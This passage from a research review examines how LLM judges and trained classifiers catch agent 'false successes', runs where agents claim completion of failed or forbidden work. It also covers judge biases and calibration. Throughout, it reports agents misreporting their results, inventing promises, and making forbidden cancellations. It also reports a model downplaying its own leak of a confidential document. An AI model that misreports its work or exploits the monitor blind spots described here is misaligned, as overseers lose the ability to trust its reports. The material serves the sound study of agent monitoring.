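That check covers what the agent claimed. Whether the claim was untrue is inferred from the final state, and this inference can go wrong in two ways. First, an agent that truthfully reports a forbidden cancellation still counts as a false success. Second, the grade itself can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which the customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds 402 and 306 dollars to get 708. The automatic check fails the run because it requires the string "1628", a total that includes the cancelled reservations.

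Nobody has counted how many of the 616 false successes are errors of this kind. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline domain of the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. τ²-bench kept that domain, and its developers may have fixed some of the faults.

### Five judges, six kinds of prompt

Advani tested the judges on a smaller sample of about 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures, balanced across domains and agents. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each returned a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani combined into a single failure score.

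Every judge worked under five conditions. It saw the full transcript, the transcript without the closing message, the full transcript with a five-point checklist, or only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results. In the fifth condition, the prompt told it to go through the full transcript turn by turn. Three judges also received the benchmark's own task specification, including the list of expected actions. These are the AUROCs for telling false successes from true ones:

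| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
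| With specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

Most of these AUROCs are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. With only about 200 runs in the comparison, an AUROC of 0.64 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.72. Small differences between cells could therefore be due to chance, and the paper's reported ceiling of 0.65 is imprecise.

The last row is the strongest evidence against the judges. The specification lists the expected actions, so a judge could check the agent's calls against it one by one, yet Sonnet scored only 0.632. Sonnet scored 0.576 on the same full transcripts without the specification, so having it helped by 0.056. It helped GPT-4o by 0.041 and made no difference to Llama. Advani instead compares the 0.632 with Sonnet's best score of 0.640, which comes from transcripts without the closing message, and concludes that judges have the information and fail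 to use it. The matched comparison shows that they may have used it a little, but not nearly as well as they should have.

Faulty labels can't explain such low scores. If a share $e$ of the runs labeled as false successes had actually succeeded, a perfect judge would still reach an AUROC of $1 - e/2$. For that AUROC to fall to 0.64, 72% of those labels would have to be wrong.

The wording of the question may have lowered the judges' scores. It asks whether the agent completed the user's task, and the prompts printed in the paper don't include the company's policy. On some tasks the agent should refuse, and the benchmark counts the refusal as a success. A judge that takes the question literally would answer "no" and raise a false alarm. The specification should have cleared up most of these cases, but it changed the scores only slightly, so the wording is probably a minor factor.

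### Confident language as an explanation

Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. The main support comes from comparing false successes with honest failures. Across all 25 combinations of judge and condition (leaving out the specification), the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so in 70% to 82% of pairs of one false success and one honest failure, the judge gave the honest failure the higher failure score. For the three judges measured, the average failure score was 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure. The pattern persisted when the honest failures with the most explicit admissions were removed.

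Honest failures differ from false successes in more than wording. An agent that gives up has often changed nothing in the database, and it may have called the tool that transfers the customer to a person. A judge can see both in the tool log. In some of the 25 combinations, the judge saw none of the agent's messages, so closing language couldn't have misled it, but the AUROC was still at most 0.30. Something in the tool calls, perhaps just the presence of a database write, must also make false successes look complete.

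The table of judge scores also suggests that confident language is not the main reason for the low scores. Removing the closing message raised the five judges' average AUROC from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing everything the agent wrote raised it to 0.54. If it were the main reason, removing it should have helped much more.

Advani better isolated the effect of wording by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. Of these runs, 45 had contained explicit signs of failure. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of those 45 (24%), so wording alone can sometimes change a verdict.

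After the rewriting, the paper's text classifier switched to "false success" on 10 of the 50 runs. It was right about those 10 and missed the other 40, because a failed run with a confident closing message is a false success by the study's own definition. The paper instead takes the 10 switches as evidence that the rewriting affected the classifier about equally. This is a poor result for the classifier, although messages rewritten by GPT-4o may not resemble the ones that agents write themselves.

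*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested newer judges on code in a larger experiment, with 21 agents and 100 software bugs. The judges saw each patch in three versions: alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a message that the same agent had written about a different bug. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed patches that the judges accepted by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes differs clearly from zero, and the 95% intervals exclude average increases of more than about 3.5 points.

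In the main test in Li's study, the judges saw only patches, with no persuasive message, and still accepted between 40% and 66% of a typical agent's failed patches. Persuasive language may have more influence in customer-service transcripts, because the agent's words make up much of the record, whereas a patch is the finished work. Overall, the evidence suggests that confident language contributes to the judges' errors but doesn't cause most of them.

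### Text classifiers on the same problem

The trained monitors in this study learned from labelled runs to separate false successes from true ones, mainly by the closing message. Advani compared a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, boosted decision trees on the same counts (XGBoost, which adds up hundreds of small trees), and the fine-tuned language model DeBERTa:

| Test runs | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | DeBERTa |
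|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| From an unseen agent model | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| From unseen tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| From the other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

The first two rows probably overstate how well the classifier would work on new tasks. In a random sample, the classifier was trained on other attempts at the same tasks, so it can learn which tasks usually go wrong. The same applies to an unseen agent model, because the other models' attempts at those tasks remain in the training data. The third row is the better guide for a service that receives new requests every day. DeBERTa, by far the largest of the three, does no better than counting words.

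A classifier performs much worse on airline runs if it was trained without any, and the same is true of retail runs. The words that mark a doubtful run differ between the two domains. Advani reports that labelled examples from the new domain help the logistic regression, which reaches 0.79 with 50 examples per class and 0.83 with 100. The boosted trees get worse, falling from 0.66 without such examples to 0.54 with 100 per class.

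Even the recovered score of 0.83 may be too high, because the airline desk has only 50 tasks and the 200 labelled runs almost certainly include attempts at many of the tasks in the test set. Collecting the labels also takes work. About one airline run in ten was a false success, so finding 100 of them means checking the outcome of about 1,000 runs. Labels also become less useful as agents and benchmarks change. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 scored 0.73 on the newer τ²-bench runs.

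For a company with no labelled runs from its own service, the choice between a trained classifier and a judge is therefore much closer than the paper implies. The transferred classifier scores 0.66 to 0.70 and the best judge scores 0.64, a difference well within the judge's margin of error.

Pooling the three domains may also inflate the classifiers' scores. Telecom supplies 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones, so a rule that checked only whether a run came from telecom would have an AUROC of 0.71 on the whole corpus. This shortcut probably doesn't explain the gap between classifier and judge, because the classifier still scored 0.834 on the judges' evaluation set, which is balanced across domains.

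On that set, Advani also combined the two scores, weighting the classifier's at 75% and the judge's at 25%, which raised the AUROC to 0.855. The scores had a correlation of 0.41, so each detects some false successes that the other misses. The gain of 0.02 on about 200 runs could still be luck, and the combination requires a model call that takes about four seconds per run, while the classifier alone takes about one millisecond.

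### The headline recall figures

The paper's most striking comparison imagines a team that reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier recovers 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. These two figures come from pools with very different shares of false successes, as the reported precision shows. The number of false successes among the flagged runs equals precision times the number flagged, and it also equals recall times the number of false successes in the pool. The share of false successes in the pool is therefore

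$$\pi = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{flag rate}}{\text{recall}}$$

The classifier had a precision of 50%, which gives a share of false successes of $0.50 \times 0.10 / 0.72 \approx 0.07$. The judge had a precision of 58%, which gives $0.58 \times 0.10 / 0.13 \approx 0.45$. Advani's figures for flag rates of 5% and 20% give nearly the same two shares. These shares also fit the study's design. The classifier's test runs kept the corpus's natural mix, with 616 false successes to 8,146 true ones, while the judge's set had about 95 false successes to 105 true ones.

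Flagging 10% of the judge's 200 runs means flagging 20, so even a perfect judge could recover only 20 of the 95 false successes, or 21%. The judge recovered 13% out of that possible 21%, while the classifier recovered 72% out of a possible 100%. Flagging at random would recover 10% on average in both cases.

The judge's results can be roughly corrected for the difference in pools. Its 20 flags contained about 12 false successes and 8 true ones, so it flagged about 8% of the true successes. In a pool like the classifier's, with 70 false successes in 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 83 runs at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold until it flags 100, and interpolating between its reported results, gives a recall of about 15%. The correction barely improves the judge's recall, because its ranking is close to random, and its precision falls from 58% to about 11%. The judge's flags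 look slightly more reliable than the classifier's in the paper's table only because the pools differ.

The classifier's reported recall also needs correcting. It was 51%, 72% and 89% at flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91, which is too high for unseen tasks but fits the random sample. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve and both curves have the same spread, an AUROC of 0.94 implies the reported 72% recall at a 10% flag rate. Under the same assumption, the AUROC of 0.83 that the boosted trees reached on unseen tasks implies a recall of about 45% at that flag rate, with about a third of the flags correct.

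On equal terms, then, the classifier would find about 45% of false successes and the judge about 15%. This threefold advantage is still large, especially for a tool that costs almost nothing to run, but it's smaller than the fourfold to eightfold advantage the paper reports.

### The AppWorld test

Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday tasks in apps. Agents end each run with a call that can record "success" or "fail" in a database. The study used only runs from two agent designs that sometimes record "fail", with four older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. These runs included 1,425 false successes, in which the agent recorded "success" but the tests failed, and 454 honest failures.

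Three judges received 100 of each, shown as bare sequences of API calls. GPT-4o had the best AUROC of the three, 0.537, when it was also given the task and a note that calls which only read data can't complete a task that requires a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 on the bare sequences and 0.274 with the same additions. The boosted trees scored 0.953.

This doesn't show that the judges failed. They were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and for all 200 runs the correct answer is no. A perfect and fully confident judge would give every run the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. To score higher, a judge would have to be more certain that the false successes had failed than that the honest failures had, and the judges weren't asked to make that distinction. Sonnet's 0.274 could mean that it wrongly accepted many false successes, or only that it found the honest failures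 more obvious. To tell which, we would need the share of runs that it judged completed.

The classifier's 0.953 is just as hard to use. It learned to separate two kinds of failure and saw no successes. One of its strongest signs of an honest failure is that the agent fetches the user's profile again after sending its final message, which may happen because the agent has recorded a failure. A company wouldn't need a model to make this distinction, since the status field already contains the agent's own report. It would need to know which of the reported successes are real. The data could have been used to test this, since Advani's counts imply that the same two designs recorded success in 2,014 runs, of which 589 passed the tests.

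### Labels taken from the text that the classifier reads

On τ²-bench, both the labels and the classifier's main features come from the closing message. Every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, while a true success can end in any way, including with a correct refusal. A classifier could therefore score well just by recognising completion phrases. If half of the true successes lacked one, matching against the pattern list alone would give an AUROC of 0.75, even though it doesn't test whether the claims are true.

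Advani ran three controls to address this objection. Removing the 30 most important terms from the boosted trees lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939. This is weak evidence, because nearly 1,900 terms contributed to the score and the neighbours of a removed phrase remained. Training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone, which is better evidence that the signal isn't confined to the labelled text. However, both of these controls used random samples, where the task can be identified from the rest of the transcript, so the classifier may have learned which tasks tend to fail.

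The third control is AppWorld, where labels and features share no text. Agents make false claims there too, even though no pattern list defines what counts as a false claim. AppWorld can't show what the τ²-bench classifier learned, because the AppWorld classifier solved a different problem.

A cleaner test would include only runs in which the agent claims to have finished, and have the judges and classifiers decide which claims are true. This would remove the classifier's shortcut and help the judges by excluding correct refusals, which they would mark as incomplete if they read the prompt literally. On τ²-bench, judges from 2024 and 2025 reached an AUROC of at most 0.64, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for classifiers trained on labelled runs from the same domains. The exact size of this gap will remain uncertain until someone runs the cleaner test.

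### Newer judges and other settings

Later studies of customer-service judges don't score false successes separately. On all τ²-bench failures together, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.73 for a policy-aware judge, and *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.794 for a frontier judge. Both figures are well above 0.64, but they include honest failures, which judges detect more easily. The AUROC on a mixture of failures is the average of the AUROCs on each kind, weighted by their shares. For example, if 45% of failures are false successes and 55% are honest, about the ratio in Advani's corpus, a judge that scores 0.60 on false successes and 0.90 on honest failures would get 0.77 overall. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the newer judges are better at detecting false successes.

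Li also tested newer judges on 1,240 conversations from the original τ-bench, again without separating false successes from other failures. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7%, so it must have caught most of the false successes, but it also rejected 79% of the successful conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best balance, with both error rates between 25% and 28%.

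Strictness alone does not make a judge useful. In a smaller τ-bench test by Naagarajan and Streif, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge flagged 97% of runs as failed, including all 64 successes. Its AUROC was 0.483, and 0.433 under a second scoring method. Naagarajan and Streif point out that some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite handover as one where the agent left part of the task undone.

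Human ratings of customer satisfaction don't reveal whether the agent succeeded either. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate how satisfied the customer would be in 150 τ²-bench conversations. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A language model that rated satisfaction without seeing the tool calls or the customer's goal scored 0.49. The human raters weren't asked whether the task was done, so this doesn't measure how well people would judge completion.

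Judges do much better when the evidence plainly contradicts the claim. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents operate robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed attempts and Codex in 71%. A separate judge that saw only the final camera frames, which the agents had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents usually made their claims without taking another look. The judge's percentages are recall figures, so they can't be compared with an AUROC without the matching false-alarm rate.

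*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that its judge could generally identify claims of success that the tool calls didn't support, though it gives no rate. In one run, an agent said it could see a reservation page it had never captured, then added the flights to the user's calendar as confirmed and announced that the booking was complete. Anyone checking the agent's tool calls could see that they didn't support its claim.

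When an agent makes a forbidden cancellation and reports it, the report matches the tool log. That may be why most of the judges in Im's study passed nearly all of the forbidden writes. Advani's category of false success includes both these runs and runs where the claimed action never happened. Sorting the 616 cases by whether the claimed action appears in the log would show whether judges fail to notice that an action never happened or fail to recognise that it was wrong. Judges would need to read the log more carefully to catch missing actions, but they would need to know the rules to catch forbidden ones.

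## What biases and blind spots affect judges of agent runs?

Most evidence of bias in language-model judges comes from chat answers and summaries, where the judge usually picks the better of two texts. A monitor of agent runs usually reads one run and decides whether it failed, so not all of these biases carry over. The larger problem for monitoring seems to be faults that the judge can't see, or that it sees but doesn't check.

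### Order of presentation

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. They asked three judges which of the two similar answers was better, then asked again with the order swapped. GPT-4 chose the same answer both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most reversals favored whichever answer came first.

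Order bias matters to teams that compare two agents' runs side by side, as Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) do in *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding agents. It can't arise when a judge reads a single run.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, for order bias by giving them pairs of identical answers and allowing ties. Their bias was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Soumik calls the problem negligible. However, identical answers and the option of a tie make the test easy, and the judges of 2023 also declared a tie whenever two answers were identical.

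The order of the candidates still affects verdicts when they differ slightly. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges choose between summaries of similar length, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges tended to favor the summary printed next to the source article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. On longer texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports contradictory verdicts from GPT-5.2 on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset. The bias also varies by model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference.

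The usual remedy for position bias is to present the two options in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it assess each criterion before choosing. Together, these two changes cut disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The judges became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always answered "equal" would also give the same verdict in both orders.

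### Length and formatting

To test whether language-model judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and inserted the reworded copy above the original. This made each answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

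A judge that scores answers one at a time can still have a length bias if it gives longer answers higher scores. Newer models differ in how they treat length. Soumik measured the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

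Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with Markdown formatting over plain prose with the same content. On 30 of these pairs, those four chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Judges might also favor agent runs that end with a neatly formatted message, but Soumik didn't test agent runs.

Controlling length removes much of the preference for longer summaries. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons at first, and 57% once every summary was held to a tenth of its article's length. Some of the original wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more. A monitor can't shorten an agent's run without losing part of the record. It could shorten or drop the closing message, but dropping it barely helped the judges in Advani's study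 of false success.

Prompting can also improve judges' agreement with human preferences. Soumik asked judges to score five criteria and reason step by step, and ran each comparison in both orders. Agreement rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance.

### Judging its own work

Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rated their own answers more favorably than people did, but they had too little data to establish a bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 favored their own summaries when comparing two at a time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of the preference when scoring a single summary, so it can affect a judge that sees only one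 run.

Some of this apparent favoritism is poor judgement. A model that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer because it would accept anyone's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally poor one from another model. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39% probability of being better. Subtracting the probability it gave to the other models' inferior answers left only 6.8 percentage points. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance.

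Under either explanation, when the same model is both agent and judge, the judge tends to miss the agent's mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this even when judges assessed one program at a time against objective tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but its baseline error rate was very low, as it judged 97% of the tests correctly. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

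Asking a model about its work in the same conversation is a bigger risk for agents. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software patches and rate whether they were correct. In a new conversation, the ratings separated failing from passing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply, mainly because incorrect patches got higher ratings. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 right after leaking it.

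The monitor's AUROC fell when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, and neither did giving it more room to reason. Copying the transcript into a new conversation restores the AUROC to 0.99. The problem is easy to miss if developers test a monitor only on other models' patches, where the AUROC was 0.99 either way. Khullar and colleagues tested mostly single actions, so the effect in long runs could be larger or smaller.

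### Damaging a good run to create a label

Studies of faults specific to agents need runs with known faults. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) creates them with a program that makes one damaging change to a good run. The judge then compares the original with the damaged copy in both orders. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the original is always the correct choice.

KC defines nine changes, including a wrong argument, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a missing step and a run cut off halfway. Another change repeats steps, so that the worse run is also the longer one. Three measures cover the faults that matter most here:

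- Trajectory-length bias is how often the judge prefers the run padded with repeated steps.
- Hallucination detection is how often it prefers the original to a copy with an invented tool call.
- Argument accuracy is how often it prefers the original to a copy with a wrong or missing argument.

KC reports no judge's score on any of the three. The published results are all for text answers and come from one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, but they show how well swapping the order of the answers can work. In English, the judge chose the undamaged answer in 81.5% of 200 comparisons and gave the same verdict in both orders for 63 of the 100 pairs. If it declared no ties, the other 37 pairs each produced one right and one wrong verdict. These account for all 37 errors, so every verdict that stayed the same in both orders was correct. However, the judge gives no usable answer on the other 37 pairs.

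One limitation of the method for detecting failure is that a run with repeated steps, though worse than the original, may still leave the database in the right state. A judge that prefers it has chosen the worse run, but hasn't necessarily mistaken a failure for a success. A company may not need a judge to catch calls to invented tools, since a program can compare each call with the list of tools that exist.

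### Planted faults and their clean twins

Mohammadi also plants faults, but has judges read one run at a time, which is closer to monitoring. The agents work at a refund desk with seven tools. A scripted agent, called the oracle, always follows the same six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies. The tools don't enforce this procedure, so an agent can issue a refund without checking eligibility.

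Each run that the fault injector alters has a clean twin, the oracle's run on the same case. If $\hat y$ is 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 when it doesn't, the judge's paired discrimination over $n$ faulty runs $\tau_i$ and their clean twins $\tau_i^0$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat y(\tau_i) - \hat y(\tau_i^0)\right]$$

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean twin, and 0 if it flags both equally often. The table compares two judges based on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One saw only the request and the final reply, while the other saw all the steps and had instructions to check each one.

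| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply only: recall (Δ) | All steps: recall (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
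| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The reply-only judge flagged three quarters of the wrong refunds, but it can't have detected the fault in any of them. In the first four rows, its input is identical for the faulty run and the clean twin, so it flags both or neither. Its recall in those rows only reflects how often it flags certain kinds of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 that ended in escalation because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Its recall is therefore high for faults that can only occur in refund cases.

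Mohammadi later reran the same judge with a newer version of the model-serving software. Recall on these four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at 0. A team tracking only recall would have concluded that its monitor had become much worse at catching these faults, although it had never been able to catch them.

Separating serious from harmless faults doesn't solve this. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of those that left the outcome correct. After subtracting the rate at which it flagged clean twins, the figures were 39% and 5%. All the remaining detection came from the two faults that change the reply.

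### Seeing the steps and checking them

The two judges in the table differ in both their instructions and what they see. To separate these effects, Mohammadi showed a judge all the steps but asked it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. Its Δ on the four hidden faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. The narrower instruction mainly reduced detection of the repeated lookup (6 of 50 caught) and the invented product code (32 of 50). The judge still caught every wrong refund. It had to see the steps to catch any of the four faults, and to catch two of them reliably it also had to be told to check the steps.

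Even the judge that checked every step usually missed invented promises. These were four sentences added to replies without any tool call to support them, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

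An invented promise is a small-scale version of false success, and these misses show that judges can overlook one even when there is little confident language around it. A separate prompt that compares each claim in the reply with the tool calls is an obvious remedy, but Mohammadi didn't test one. Taking a majority vote over three runs of the judge tripled the time per agent run and didn't help, because all three verdicts were wrong on 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed.

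A rule-based checker complements the judge only partly. Its eight rules caught every fault of four types, with no false alarms on clean runs, but caught none of the repeated lookups or invented promises. An extra rule that required the oracle's exact sequence of calls worked for the scripted agent, catching all the repeated lookups. It was too rigid when a real model drove the agent, flagging 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed.

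The real model's runs also cast doubt on the size of the step-checking judge's advantage. That judge flagged 6 of the 13 early stops that the checker found and 4 of the other 47 runs, while the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. The two rates differ by about 38 points for the step-checking judge and 46 for the reply-only judge, so seeing the steps gave no advantage here. This comparison is very imprecise because it has only 13 failures, and the checker can't detect two of the fault types. Still, the step-checking judge did much worse on these natural early stops than on planted ones, where it caught 44 of 50. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read like a resolution, which the injector never produces.

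### Confidence in the refund-desk experiment

Mohammadi asked each judge to rate its confidence in its verdict from 0.5 to 1. The expected calibration error was 0.253 for the reply-only judge and 0.033 for the step-checking judge. Their recall and false-alarm rates imply that the reply-only judge was right on about 63% of the 400 runs and the step-checking judge on about 89%.

These figures are for a set in which three quarters of the runs were faulty. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge that flagged almost every run, had a calibration error of 0.148, lower than the reply-only judge's. It was right 74% of the time and usually gave its confidence as 0.9. If only 5% of runs were faulty and it behaved the same way, it would be right about 5% of the time, and its calibration error would rise to about 0.84.

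Both models are small, and a stronger one might catch the invented promises. No model could score above 0 on the first four faults by reading only the request and reply, which don't contain the information needed to detect them.

### Rubrics without a suitable category

A judge can also detect a fault but have nowhere to record it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

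The 0% is little evidence of how well the judge works, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the cart or order confirmation. The judge's rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 as brand voice problems.

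Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges catch faults visible in a single message more often than faults that span several, such as an agent losing track of which order the customer is confirming. This is plausible, but they support it with ratings such as "low" and "very low" instead of detection rates, and the judge's notes appear to describe many faults that span several messages. The notes don't prove that detection is good, since a judge that flags a bug in 57% of conversations may be producing many false alarms. The evidence that categories are missing is stronger. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding them, but doing so would change nothing here unless the company also connected the scores to the gate.

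### Long transcripts

If judges lose track of what happened several messages ago, long runs should be harder for them. The clearest figures are for a related task, finding the step that caused a known failure. *DeFA* (2026) tests a method that does this using the dependencies between steps. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, the method found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130.

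Part of that drop comes from the task itself, because a longer run gives the judge more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 5% of the time in a run of 20 steps and just over 1% in a run of 80. Relative to guessing, the method did no worse on the long runs. The result shows only that judges often can't say where a long run went wrong, not that they are worse at deciding whether it failed. Run length can also predict failure by itself, so a fair test of judges would need to compare long and short runs with similar failure rates.

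The position of the decisive step could also affect whether a judge catches a failure. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. A direct test would be to move the same fault to different steps and measure how often a judge catches it. Mohammadi's experiment can't show whether position matters, because each type of fault always occurs at the same step and the oracle's runs have only six steps.

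Breaking up the judge's work helps it find the faulty step. *DeFA*'s method beat the best alternative by 12.5 percentage points on the Who&When runs of 11 to 32 steps. It needed about nine model calls per run, compared with about seven for the strongest alternative on the benchmark overall. The evidence that breaking up the work improves verdicts on whole runs is weaker. *DigiData* (2025) describes a judge of phone agents that summarizes each step before deciding, but only to shorten the input while maintaining accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' phone study, the more elaborate judging methods did no better than the simple one, and Im's judge did hardly any better on forbidden writes with full transcripts than with shortened ones.

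Run length could also undermine comparisons between agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. Its planned test of whether run length has this effect has not yet been done. A team that switches to an agent that takes twice as many steps should check the judge against a fresh sample of labelled runs.

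## Are the probabilities that judges give calibrated?

Judges' probabilities are usually not calibrated. Most of the judges that researchers have checked are overconfident, and many give only a handful of distinct values. A team with labelled runs can correct much of the miscalibration, but the correction doesn't make the judge any better at telling failures from successes. Researchers have rarely measured calibration on whole agent runs, so most of the evidence comes from judges of summaries, code patches and pairs of answers.

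### A number written in the answer

The simplest way to get a probability from a judge is to prompt it to end its answer with a confidence between 0 and 100. The model generates this number as it does any other text, so nothing ensures that judgments given a confidence of 90 are correct 90% of the time.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

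Those models were rating their own answers, but judges have the same habit. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) counts how many levels of a 0–100 scale three judges effectively used. If $p_i$ is the share of scores equal to $i$, the effective number of levels is

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

A judge that used ten numbers equally often would have $D = 10$. The three judges used 33 to 37 different numbers, but so unevenly that $D$ was only between 9 and 12. One of them, a DeepSeek model, gave 85, 75, 45 or 65 about 70% of the time.

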